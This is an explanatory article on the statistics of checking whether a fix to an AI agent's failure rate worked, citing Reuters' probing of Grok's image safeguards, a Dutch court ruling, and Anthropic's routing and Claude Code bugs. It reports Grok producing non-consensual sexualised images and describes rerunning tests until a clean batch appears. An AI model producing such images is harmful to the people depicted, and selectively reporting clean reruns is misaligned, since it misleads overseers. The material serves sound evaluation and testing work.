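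That morning is probably when somebody decides to act. The engineer edits the instructions, and the next day only two probes fail. The failure rate was 20% all along, but the edit seems to have cut it from 50%. This is called regression to the mean. After an extreme result that was partly luck, the next one tends to be closer to the average. Even without the edit, the next morning would bring fewer than five failures 97% of the time.

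The frequency of real faults also rises and falls, which makes the comparison harder. Anthropic deployed its routing fix four days after the worst hour of misrouting. Comparing later results with that hour would have made almost any action look successful, because every other hour was better by definition. Anthropic had a stronger reason to trust its fix because its engineers had found the faulty routing.

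The engineer can avoid most of the problem by collecting a new baseline instead of using the results that alarmed her. After deciding to act, but before repairing the agent, she can send it a fresh set of probes and compare the results after the repair with those. This removes the effect of having first tested on an unusually bad morning, but it won't help if the fault was already fading by itself.

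### Running the test again until it is clean

An engineer who believes in her repair may treat a failed probe as a fluke and run the test again. With *p* at 20%, a batch of ten probes comes back clean 10.7% of the time. If she runs up to ten batches and stops at the first clean one, she has a 68% chance of getting one, because 1 − (1 − 0.107)¹⁰ is 0.68. She can then truthfully report ten clean responses in a row even though her repair did not work.

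Her manager may see only the final batch. If the engineer had planned only one batch, a clean result could raise his confidence in the fix from 70% to 95.6%. If he knows that she would have run up to ten, his confidence should rise only to about 77%, because a broken agent would still have given her a clean final batch to report two times in three. If he learns that nine batches failed before the tenth passed, he knows of at least nine failures in 100 probes, which is strong evidence that the fault remains.

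Ten useless edits to the instructions, with a batch after each, give the same 68% chance that one of them appears to work. The last edit may also work only for the wording of the test prompt.

An engineer may have a good reason to repeat a failed probe, such as the policy search being down or the tester using the wrong account. But she should be able to name the problem and show that it affected that probe, and she should apply the same scrutiny to clean responses. A clean rerun doesn't cancel the earlier failure, because she should expect an intermittent fault to produce failures followed by successes.

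### How Reuters tested Grok's new restrictions

In January 2026, journalists tested an announced fix to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, with enough prompts to estimate a failure rate. Grok had been producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that on 14 January xAI announced measures to stop the Grok account on the social network X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing.

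Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts on 14–16 January and for 29 of 43 on 27–28 January, according to the fuller account of the Reuters tests in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

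The second round showed that Grok would still make these images. A reporter who sent only one prompt that week would have had about a one-in-three chance of getting none, and might have concluded that the restrictions worked.

It is less clear whether Grok had improved. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, and the two sets of prompts may not have been equally demanding. Reuters also had no rate from before the announcement. The companies did not answer its questions about what had changed between the rounds.

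Not all the clean responses were refusals. Grok failed to produce the requested images 24 times, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. Sometimes it returned nothing, a generic error or pictures of different people, so some of the apparent improvement could have been malfunction. The company's 14 January announcement concerned the Grok account's activity on X, where Reuters found that the flood of such images had subsided. The tests refute a broader claim, that Grok had stopped making these images anywhere.

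The companies made a broader claim in a Dutch lawsuit. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) quotes a letter of 6 March in which their lawyers categorically rejected any suggestion that Grok still permitted intimate images of real people without consent. On 9 March Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online abuse, used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. The companies replied that they had repeated the foundation's prompts and Grok had refused. The court found this "insufficient to dispel doubts" about the safeguards, and on 26 March it banned the practice, with a penalty of €100,000 per day of non-compliance.

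Jahangir (2026) explains in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that the case depended on whether the companies had made it impossible to generate such images, as they claimed, or whether reasonable doubt remained. One video was enough to raise that doubt. It would have been much weaker evidence against a claim that Grok refuses 99% of such requests. The companies had themselves told the court that a complete guarantee was technically impossible. Their clean reruns came from the version of Grok built into X, so they might not have tested the version that made the video.

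## How many clean responses are enough?

To use Bayes' rule, the engineer had to guess beforehand how likely her fix was to work, and a colleague could reasonably have guessed differently. She can avoid that guess by asking how high the agent's failure rate could still be after a run of clean responses. The answer depends only on the number of responses if the probes are independent, but probes sent in one burst often aren't.

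### What a clean run rules out

An agent with failure rate *p* gives *n* clean responses in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 50%, ten in a row would be a one-in-a-thousand fluke, so an engineer who sees ten can dismiss 50%. She can't dismiss 20%, because an agent that bad would still produce such a run more than one time in ten. By convention, statisticians dismiss any rate at which the run had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest rate that survives solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

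*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For long runs, it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations, and advised using it for series of more than 30 patients.

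| Clean responses in a row | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

At 95% confidence, one clean response rules out only failure rates above 95%. After 100 clean responses with no failures, the refund agent could still be misquoting the rule to nearly three customers in a hundred.

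The 95% means that an engineer who always calculates the bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. The chance that this particular agent's failure rate is under the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what she believed before testing. If she thought every failure rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, she should be 95% sure that the agent's rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), which is 23.8% after ten clean responses and 2.9% after 100. Both figures are close to the bounds she calculated with the first method.

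They agree less well when she needs a single best estimate. After 100 clean responses, that same starting belief gives an expected failure rate of about 1%, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral starting beliefs can conflict, and recommends basing the starting belief on what the analyst knows. It also warns against using an upper bound as an estimate in later decisions. If the refund agent handles 10,000 questions a month, a company that treats a 3% bound as its estimate will plan for 300 wrong answers, which is nearly the worst case.

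Adding up rule-of-three bounds also makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5% level, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose the engineer asks five different refund questions 20 times each and gets 100 clean responses. The bound on each question's failure rate is 13.9%, so the average of the five bounds is also 13.9%. But the chance of seeing no failures depends on all 100 probes, and the bound on the average failure rate across the five questions is only 2.95%. She therefore has good evidence about refund questions as a group but not much about any one of them.

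### Why the usual error bars fail

Many engineers would instead use the error bars in their evaluation software. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged developers of language models to report error bars and gave the textbook formula, which relies on the central limit theorem. For a measured rate *r* on *n* questions, the 95% interval is *r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). If no probe fails, *r* is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, so even a single clean probe would appear to prove that the agent never fails. One failure in 20 gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a failure rate can't be negative.

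Miller was writing mainly about benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions, where the formula works. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on smaller benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, so they knew the true accuracy behind every set and could count how often an interval contained it. Even at 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Resampling the data (bootstrapping) also did poorly.

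Two alternatives worked well: the Bayesian interval that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula included in common statistics packages. For one failure in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0.9% to 23.6%. The table above uses the exact method, known as Clopper-Pearson, whose intervals contain the true rate at least as often as the stated confidence level. Bowyer and colleagues consider these intervals wider than necessary, but a slightly wide interval does little harm when the main concern is wrongly concluding that a fix worked.

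### How many probes it takes to see a rare fault

The same equation gives the number of probes needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

*n* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*), rounded up

Anthropic's figures for its routing error of August and September 2025 show how much the number of clean responses needed can vary for one fault. The figures are counts of misrouted requests, many of which probably still got good answers, so a tester who judges only by the answers needs more probes. The last column assumes, for illustration, that one misrouted request in ten got a visibly bad answer.

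| Where and when | Share of requests misrouted | Probes for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server | Probes for a 95% chance of a visibly bad answer, if one in ten is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Sonnet 4 requests, worst hour | 16% | 18 | 186 |
| All Sonnet 4 requests, early August | 0.8% | 373 | 3,744 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1,663 | about 16,600 |
| Google's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | at least 749,000 | at least 7.5 million |

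Twenty probes would probably have reached a wrong server during the worst hour, but probably not at any time in early August. No realistic number of probes would have found the error on Vertex AI, but hardly any customers there encountered it.

When a fault is rare, ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many clean trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that keeping the risk of a false all-clear below 5% takes 299 clean trials at a failure rate of 1%, 2,995 at 0.1% and 29,956 at 0.01%. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is therefore more than large enough to test for a 1% failure rate, but a model that gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of getting through all 520 without one. Kaur advises developers to publish the upper bound on the failure rate, which is 0.57% for 520 clean trials, instead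 of reporting that no harmful outputs appeared.

Cost also limits how many probes a company can run. *AgentAssay* puts the model provider's fees at between one cent and $1 for a single trial, and at $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model. At one cent each, 373 probes cost less than $4, so a company with a simple refund agent has little reason to stop at ten. If the agent does an hour's research for every answer, 373 probes could cost more than $5,000.

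### Comparing before and after

So far the engineer has used only the responses she got after the fix. If she also measured a baseline rate, she can ask whether the fix changed anything.

Say two probes in 20 failed before the fix and none in 20 afterwards. If the fix did nothing, the two failures were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40 probes. The chance that the first fell in the "before" group is 20/40, and the chance that the second then did too is 19/39, so the chance of both is 0.24. A useless fix would therefore produce a result this favourable about one time in four. This calculation is a one-sided Fisher's exact test, meaning that it checks only for improvement.

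With eight failures in 100 before and none in 100 after, the same reasoning gives 100/200 × 99/199 × 98/198 and so on for eight terms, which comes to 0.003. The two examples have similar failure rates, 10% and 8% before and zero after, but they differ in how many failures the fix had the chance to prevent. With equal groups of at least 20 probes each, a clean "after" group can bring the probability below the usual 5% threshold only if the baseline had at least five failures.

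If it is too late to collect a larger baseline, the engineer can still send more probes now. If she saw two failures in 20 probes before the fix and none in 100 after it, the chance that both failures would fall in the first 20 probes is about 3%, assuming the fix had no effect. With only one failure in the first 20, she would need 380 clean responses to bring that chance down to 5%.

Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is conservative with small samples. It corresponds to a Bayesian analysis whose starting assumptions are as unfavorable as possible to the conclusion. They prefer to treat all possible rates as equally likely, both before and after the fix, and then calculate the probability that the rate fell. For the refund agent, that probability is 88% in the small example and 99.8% in the large one. A company might reasonably keep a harmless fix that has an 88% chance of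 having lowered the rate, but it shouldn't treat the problem as solved.

Partial improvements are harder to show. Cutting a failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would spare many customers, but Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting that drop takes about 3,679 prompts before the fix and the same number after, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Miller gives an example of comparing models in which detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions.

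Miller also describes two ways to get a more precise estimate from the same amount of testing. One is to put the same questions to both versions and compare the scores question by question, which cancels out the variation in difficulty between questions. In his example, where the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third.

Testers can also ask each question several times and average the scores, but the benefit soon runs out. If questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third and asking six times cuts it by five-ninths, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from which questions the tester happened to choose. Asking one refund question 100 times therefore gives a precise estimate of the failure rate for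 that question but leaves the rate for refund questions in general almost as uncertain as before.

### Lower than before, or low enough?

A drop from eight failures in 100 responses to none is strong evidence that the engineer's fix lowered the failure rate. But after 100 clean responses, the rate could still be as high as 2.95%. If the operator tolerates at most 1%, the engineer needs 299 clean responses to show that the fix is good enough, whatever the failure rate was before it.

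Suppose instead that she took no baseline and then got 300 clean responses. The agent's failure rate on these probes is very probably below 1%, which is low enough for the operator to accept, but she has no evidence that her edit is the reason. The fault may have disappeared when somebody restarted a server, and it could come back after another restart.

A manager deciding whether to keep or revert the edit needs to know whether the rate fell. If the decision is whether to let the agent quote refund rules at all, the manager needs to know whether the rate is tolerable.

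### Allowing for an occasional failure

Requiring a perfect run also rejects many agents that are good enough. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* gives an example with a 1% tolerance, where the rule requires 299 trials without an event. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the tolerance, the run stays clean only 22% of the time. For the refund engineer, nearly four in five fixes with that failure rate would fail the test.

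She can relax the rule if she does so before testing. Suppose she can tolerate a 2% failure rate and the fix has brought the rate down to 0.1%. Under the strict rule, she sends 149 probes and accepts no failures. An agent that still fails 2% of the time then passes the test 5% of the time, as intended, but her good fix fails the test 14% of the time. If she instead sends 236 probes and accepts at most one failure, the bad agent still passes only 5% of the time, but the good fix passes almost 98% of the time, so the 87 extra probes prevent most of the false alarms.

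These percentages hold only if she keeps to the plan. Suppose she starts the 149-probe test, gets one failure, and then switches to the 236-probe test, counting the probes she has already run. An agent with a 2% failure rate now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.5%. If she instead restarts the count after each failure, as in the earlier reruns, and allows herself 298 probes to get 149 clean responses in a row, the chance is about 20%.

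*Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule of three to decide when to stop collecting an agent's conversations. If 150 conversations contain no new kind of decision, then fewer than 2% of future ones should contain one, with 95% confidence. But the paper acknowledges that the rule assumes the number of conversations was chosen in advance, so the 95% becomes approximate if the developer checks after every conversation. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, raises the same concern about repeatedly prompting deployed models and recommends "anytime-valid" methods, which keep their error rates however often the tester checks the results.

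### A test that lets the engineer stop early

The ancestor of these methods is more than 80 years old. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described a test in which the tester looks after every observation and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. The refund engineer could run it like this:

1. She picks a failure rate she would be happy with, 0.1%, and one she would refuse, 2%. She accepts a 5% risk of error each way.
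2. She keeps a score that starts at 1. It measures how many times more probable the results so far would be at 2% than at 0.1%.
3. After each clean response she multiplies the score by 0.98/0.999, or about 0.981. After each failure she multiplies it by 0.02/0.001, which is 20.
4. If the score falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, she accepts the fix. If it rises to 0.95/0.05, or 19, she rejects it. Otherwise she sends another probe.

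Each clean response lowers the score by about 2%, so it takes 154 of them from the start to reach 1/19. One failure raises the score as much as 156 clean responses lower it. If one failure occurs along the way and doesn't end the test, she needs 310 clean responses in total. In practice she can use a table instead of multiplying.

| Failures so far | Reject the fix if the latest failure came after no more than this many clean responses in total | Accept the fix once clean responses reach |
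|---|---|---|
| 0 | cannot reject yet | 154 |
| 1 | 2 | 310 |
| 2 | 158 | 466 |
| 3 | 314 | 622 |

A failure on any of the first three probes is enough to reject the fix, because a failure that early is almost 20 times as likely from an agent that fails 2% of probes as from one that fails 0.1%.

Checking the score after every probe does no harm here because Wald set the limits for constant checking. If the fix is good, the score has at most a one-in-19 chance of reaching 19, no matter how long the engineer continues. The limits are slightly approximate because the score moves in jumps. Working through all possible sequences gives a 5.1% chance of accepting an agent at 2% and a 1.6% chance of rejecting one at 0.1%.

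The test needs about 176 probes on average when the agent is at 0.1% and about 99 when it is at 2%, compared with 236 every time under the fixed plan. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average at either rate. *AgentAssay* applied Wald's test to agents in online shopping, customer support and code generation, and reports 78% fewer trials than with a fixed number. That figure isn't necessarily typical, because the saving depends on the rates being compared and on how the agent really behaves. The refund engineer needs 25% fewer probes on average if her fix is good and 58% fewer if it isn't.

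Wald's guarantee covers only the two rates she named. An agent with a 0.5% failure rate passes this test about 71% of the time, and one with a 1% failure rate passes about 31% of the time. If she accepts the fix, her results fit a rate of 0.1% much better than 2%, but they don't show that the rate is 0.1%. If anything over 1% would be unacceptable, she should have used 1% instead of 2% and expected a longer test.

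The test also has no fixed end, so an unlucky run can need more probes than the budget allows. *AgentAssay* sensibly allows a third verdict, inconclusive, besides pass and fail. An engineer who runs out of money after 250 probes with one failure should report those numbers and call the result inconclusive.

### Failures too rare to see

A low failure rate can still mean many failures in a busy service. A thousand clean responses are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 30 wrong answers a month for an agent that handles 10,000 refund questions a month. Even at a rate of 0.01%, the agent would have a 63% chance of giving at least one wrong answer that month.

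The gap is wider when people can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task with several stages. In one example, evaluators start the agent ten times at each of four stages, and it never gets through one. They want to be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every mistake sends the agent back to the beginning, the clean record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts, by the paper's simplest calculation. If the agent keeps its progress after a mistake, the same record supports the claim for only ten attempts. A customer who rewords a request until the refund agent gives way is in a similar position, especially if the agent remembers what it has already conceded.

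In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to show up in a test of limited size. A safe answer doesn't show how likely an unsafe one was. Two questions may both have produced safe answers, even though one would produce an unsafe answer once in 50 tries and the other once in a million. So the researchers measured each question's probability of producing an unsafe answer, which they call its elicitation probability.

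Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities. To predict how high these probabilities will get, the researchers convert each probability *q* to a score, −log(−log *q*). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise by a constant amount each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The researchers therefore fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

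One test of this method used 100,000 machine-written requests for instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Samples of 100 to 1,000 requests were used to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any one of 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to predict 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

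A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a clean test of 900 requests gives no estimate of the worst request among 90,000. The method is less useful for checking a fix. In most of the experiments, the researchers read the probabilities from the model's calculations, which someone typing into a chat window can't do. The alternative is to send each request many times. In a smaller trial, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each request, and raised that to 500 when fewer than ten requests had produced a bad answer. But if the refund agent gives only clean responses, there are no scores to fit a line to. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users would send the same kinds of request as the testers, and they didn't test forecasts for deployments more than about a thousand times the size of the sample.

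The refund engineer can use part of this idea without the forecasting. Before the repair, she could ask 20 versions of the refund question ten times each to see which fail most. If one wording fails 40% of the time, six clean responses to it after the repair are enough to rule out the old rate, since the chance of getting six in a row at that rate is 0.6⁶, or just under 5%. This is a quick way to catch a fix that did nothing, but it leaves the other 19 wordings untested.

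## How long must the checking go on?

The probe counts so far assume independent trials, but a live agent's responses may not be independent. Suppose the refund agent's fault affects only a few servers, and 0.8% of conversations land on one of them. Suppose also that routing is sticky, as it was at Anthropic, so the turns of a conversation tend to go to the same server. If the engineer holds 38 conversations of ten turns each and gets 380 clean responses, she has run far fewer than 380 independent trials. She needs 373 independent ones for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

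But the routing software picks a server once per conversation, so she has run 38 trials, not 380. The chance that all 38 conversations miss the bad servers is 0.992³⁸, or 74%. She needs 373 separate conversations, and one turn in each is enough if a bad server always gives a wrong answer.

### Responses that share a cause

Responses from one conversation are often alike without being identical. Statisticians measure this with the within-group correlation, ρ. It is 0 if responses in the same conversation are no more alike than responses from different ones, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With *m* responses per conversation, the correlation multiplies the variance of the measured failure rate by

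1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

This factor is called the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative. *A large seroprevalence survey of brucellosis in cattle herds* used it to plan a study in northern Nigeria. The researchers would have needed 93 farms chosen independently, but they wanted to visit about 13 farms in each district and assumed a correlation of 0.15. That gave a design effect of 2.8, so they needed 261 farms. At the same correlation, the refund engineer's 380 responses are as informative as about 162 independent ones.

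The correlation is hard to guess. When Miller accounted for groups of related questions in real evaluations, the standard error roughly tripled on one reading test but rose by only about 10% on another. Since variance is the square of the standard error, the first test gave about as precise an estimate as a ninth as many independent questions would have.

Extra responses from the same group soon stop helping. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, planned checks on records kept by community health workers in Rwanda. With a correlation of 0.1 between records from the same worker, supervisors could check one household for each of 20 workers. To keep the risk of error as low with only two workers, they would need 68 households from each, but each worker covers only 40 to 60. At a correlation of 0.15, no number of households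 from two workers would be enough.

The design effect is only a rough guide when no probe fails. Suppose the failure rate is 0.8% and the correlation is 0.15. The design effect implies that 38 ten-turn conversations would miss the fault 27% of the time. But the chance of missing it is 20% if the same failure rate and correlation arise because about 5% of conversations reach a bad server, which gets about 16% of answers wrong. The chance is 16% if failure rates instead vary smoothly between conversations, following the beta-binomial model that Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues used.

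The engineer also can't estimate the correlation from a clean run. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues had to exclude simulated surveys with no errors when they estimated it. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups instead of single responses. This is sound when some responses fail, but when none do, it gives an error bar of zero width, as the textbook formula does. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model gave accurate intervals for small sets of grouped questions, but after a clean run its interval depends heavily on what the analyst assumed about the correlation.

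The engineer could estimate the correlation from failures she recorded before the fix or, more cautiously, count each conversation as one trial. From 38 clean conversations, she could then conclude with 95% confidence that the fault would appear in at most 7.6% of such conversations. If she had treated the 380 responses as independent, she would have claimed a bound of 0.8%. The 7.6% bound holds however strongly the responses within a conversation are correlated, but it still requires the conversations to be independent, which they may not be if she held all 38 on the same quiet evening.

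### Faults that appear only at certain times

Suppose the policy search times out on 5% of requests, but only between nine and ten on Monday mornings. The engineer needs to send 59 probes within that hour for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Probes sent at other times can't detect this fault. A script that probes every five minutes sends 2,016 probes a week, but only 12 of them fall within that hour, so it has a 46% chance of catching the fault in a given week and needs five weeks to reach 95%. If the engineer knows which hour matters, she can send all 59 probes during that hour next Monday.

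Google says that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a release at a quiet time probably wouldn't reveal them. A few heavy loads happen too rarely to wait for. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, the service behind Google's satellite maps received 25 times its normal peak traffic on Christmas Eve 2011, when a website let people follow Santa's journey. Engineers can generate artificial traffic to prepare for such a day, although Google warns that it may not reproduce the way real traffic shifts.

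It is less clear whether the quality of a model's answers varies with the time of day or the day of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent one fixed version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score was 0.63 out of 1. They attributed about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to repeating patterns, which together changed the score by up to 0.14. They suggested that server load might be the cause.

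The evidence for those patterns is fairly weak. Tschisgale and Wulff tested 88 frequencies, each at a 5% threshold, so chance alone should have produced about four apparent rhythms. They found six, none at exactly 24 hours. They also acknowledge that they tested only one problem and did not establish a cause. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran a GPT-4.1 agent over five days, including a weekend. Responses came faster at the weekend, but the quality of the results stayed fairly stable, though that comparison left out runs that failed altogether.

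Anthropic says it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load. This policy doesn't rule out bugs whose effects vary with load, and the company's compiler bug probably depended on load through batch size.

Tschisgale and Wulff advise spreading measurements evenly over at least a full week. This is sensible even if the rhythms they report turn out to be noise, and it also makes a before-and-after comparison fairer. Google calls time one of the biggest sources of change in what engineers measure, and warns that a Monday release may lead them to compare a working day with a weekend. If the refund engineer measured her baseline on a busy Monday and tests the repair on Sunday, the agent may do better only because fewer customers are using it.

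### Waiting for a burst

Other faults come in unpredictable bursts, such as when a supplier's database stalls. If bursts arrive at random and average one a week, the chance of meeting none in *t* weeks is e⁻ᵗ, which is 37% after one week, 14% after two and 5% after three. The engineer has to watch for about three weeks to have a 95% chance of meeting a burst, and longer if her probes might miss it.

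The table assumes that each burst lasts an hour and that 20% of requests fail during it.

| Time between probes | Chance of catching a burst that occurs | Weeks for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Total probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% | 15 | about 2,500 |
| 15 minutes | 59% | 5.1 | about 3,400 |
| 5 minutes | 93% | 3.2 | about 6,500 |
| 1 minute | over 99.9% | 3.0 | about 30,000 |

Probing every five minutes instead of every hour shortens the checking by almost 12 weeks. Increasing the rate to one probe a minute takes more than four times as many probes and saves less than two more days. The engineer can't get below three weeks by probing more often, because a burst may not have occurred by then.

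She also has to know how often bursts came before the fix, and she probably has only a rough idea. Suppose she saw three in the three weeks before the fix and none in the three weeks after. As with the before-and-after probe counts, a useless fix could give that result by luck, with a chance of one in eight. To bring that chance below 5%, she has to watch for just over five weeks after the fix without seeing a burst.

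When a trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. An engineer who reports 6,500 clean responses should likewise say whether she collected them over three weeks or in an afternoon.

### A fix that has not reached every server

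Operators often install a fix gradually, so early probes may reach a mixture of repaired and unrepaired servers. Suppose the refund agent failed 20% of the time before the repair. The repair works perfectly but has reached only 60% of servers, so probes spread across all the servers will fail 8% of the time. The engineer might conclude that her repair only partly works, when she needs to wait for it to reach the remaining servers. If her probes reach only repaired servers, she may close the ticket while 40% of customers are still using the old version.

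Anthropic finished installing its routing fix of 4 September 2025 on its own platform and Google's Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Amazon Bedrock by 18 September. But *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on the company's public status page, already stated on 9 September that a fix for the Sonnet 4 problem "has been rolled out". On 12 September Anthropic wrote that it saw no ongoing issues, and it closed the incident on 17 September.

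These statements may be compatible. The fix could have reached most of the affected traffic early and the rest later, and the incident log did not cover Bedrock. Still, a Bedrock customer who began testing on 12 September because of that entry could have been testing servers without the fix. Anthropic also corrected its list of models affected by a second bug. On 9 September it said the bug was resolved and named Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, but three days later it added Opus 3.

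Each probe's record should therefore include the versions of the model, instructions and harness that produced the response, as well as the server or region, platform, conversation and time. The engineer can then start counting clean responses on each route when the fix arrives there, and set aside failures from servers that don't have it. Google points out that during a gradual release, the live system by design doesn't match any single version in its code records. A live test can find a bug that engineers have already fixed in a newer file. Google recommends that monitoring software track every version in use on both sides of a connection, so that engineers can check each combination.

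Outsiders usually can't see most of this. They can record the platform, account, conversation and time, and should avoid combining results from different platforms.

Overlapping changes cause the same confusion even when nothing has been repaired. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its coding agent worse. Each affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic reversed the first on 7 April and fixed the second on 10 April, then introduced the third on 16 April. Someone who tested only for the first problem on 8 April could have got clean responses from an agent that still had the second.

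That second problem also appeared only after a delay. Anthropic wanted Claude Code to discard its old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, it discarded earlier reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. A thousand test prompts in fresh sessions would have missed this, because a tester had to start a session, leave it for over an hour and then continue for several turns.

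### How long should a soak period be?

A soak period is a fixed time during which engineers watch a change before they trust it or extend it to more users. Google's rule of thumb for releases is to start with 0.1% of user traffic and increase it tenfold every 24 hours, while varying the location of the upgraded servers. The release reaches everyone on the fourth day.

This schedule limits how many people a bad release can harm, but its value as a test depends on traffic. A service with ten million requests a day sends 10,000 of them to the new version on the first day. The refund agent gets about 333 questions a day, so roughly 37 customers would use the new version in the first three days. Even if someone graded every answer and found no errors, the failure rate could still be as high as 7.8%. Three days also don't cover a full week, so a release that starts on a Monday reaches everyone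 before the weekend.

Small early stages are especially unlikely to reveal faults in which one request damages data that a later request reads. Google says that most bugs occur in proportion to traffic, but these occur in proportion to the square of traffic. At 0.1% of traffic, they would be a million times rarer than at full release. The refund agent could have such a fault if it saved a mistaken note about the policy where later conversations could find it.

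Google's chapter on staged releases gives no standard length for a trial. Google advises engineers to consider how often they release, how varied the requests are and whether the trial includes heavy load. For systems that process long jobs, the trial should last at least as long as one job. If a refund takes five days from the first message to the payment, a one-day trial can't show whether the agent completes refunds correctly.

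After its problems in spring 2026, Anthropic promised soak periods, a broader set of evaluations and gradual releases for any change that might make its model less capable, but it did not say how long the soak periods would be. Time alone would not have revealed the problem with the change of 16 April, an instruction to keep responses short. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks, and its evaluations had shown no decline. When it later ran a broader set, one evaluation fell by 3%, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

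Many operators probably set soak periods by habit. A day or a week is often reasonable when nobody knows a fault's timing, but an operator should be able to say which faults that period could reveal. The three-week watch for weekly bursts is based on a measured rate, and would become three months if bursts came monthly. If failures are independent and equally likely at any time, the engineer can stop as soon as she has sent enough probes, even if that takes only ten minutes.

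### When a validation expires

A validation describes the agent as it was during the test. Google says past reliability is a strong guide to the future only if the system stays completely unchanged, or engineers can confidently describe every change and allow for it. Agents rarely stay unchanged for long, and Google reports that new software or settings trigger most of its incidents.

For the refund agent, any of these changes should end the validation until someone repeats the relevant probes:

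- a new model version, including one that the provider introduces without notice;
- an edit to the instructions, whether by the engineer or by the platform that adds its own;
- a change to the policy, the search tool or the documents it reads, which may also change the right answer;
- a change in how the harness stores, summarises or deletes earlier messages;
- new hardware, serving software or routing rules;
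- the removal of a workaround;
- traffic well above the level at which she tested.

Some of these changes look harmless, as Anthropic's August 2025 load-balancing change did. In 2026, an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning hid the idle-session bug in most command-line sessions, so undoing that change could have made the bug visible again.

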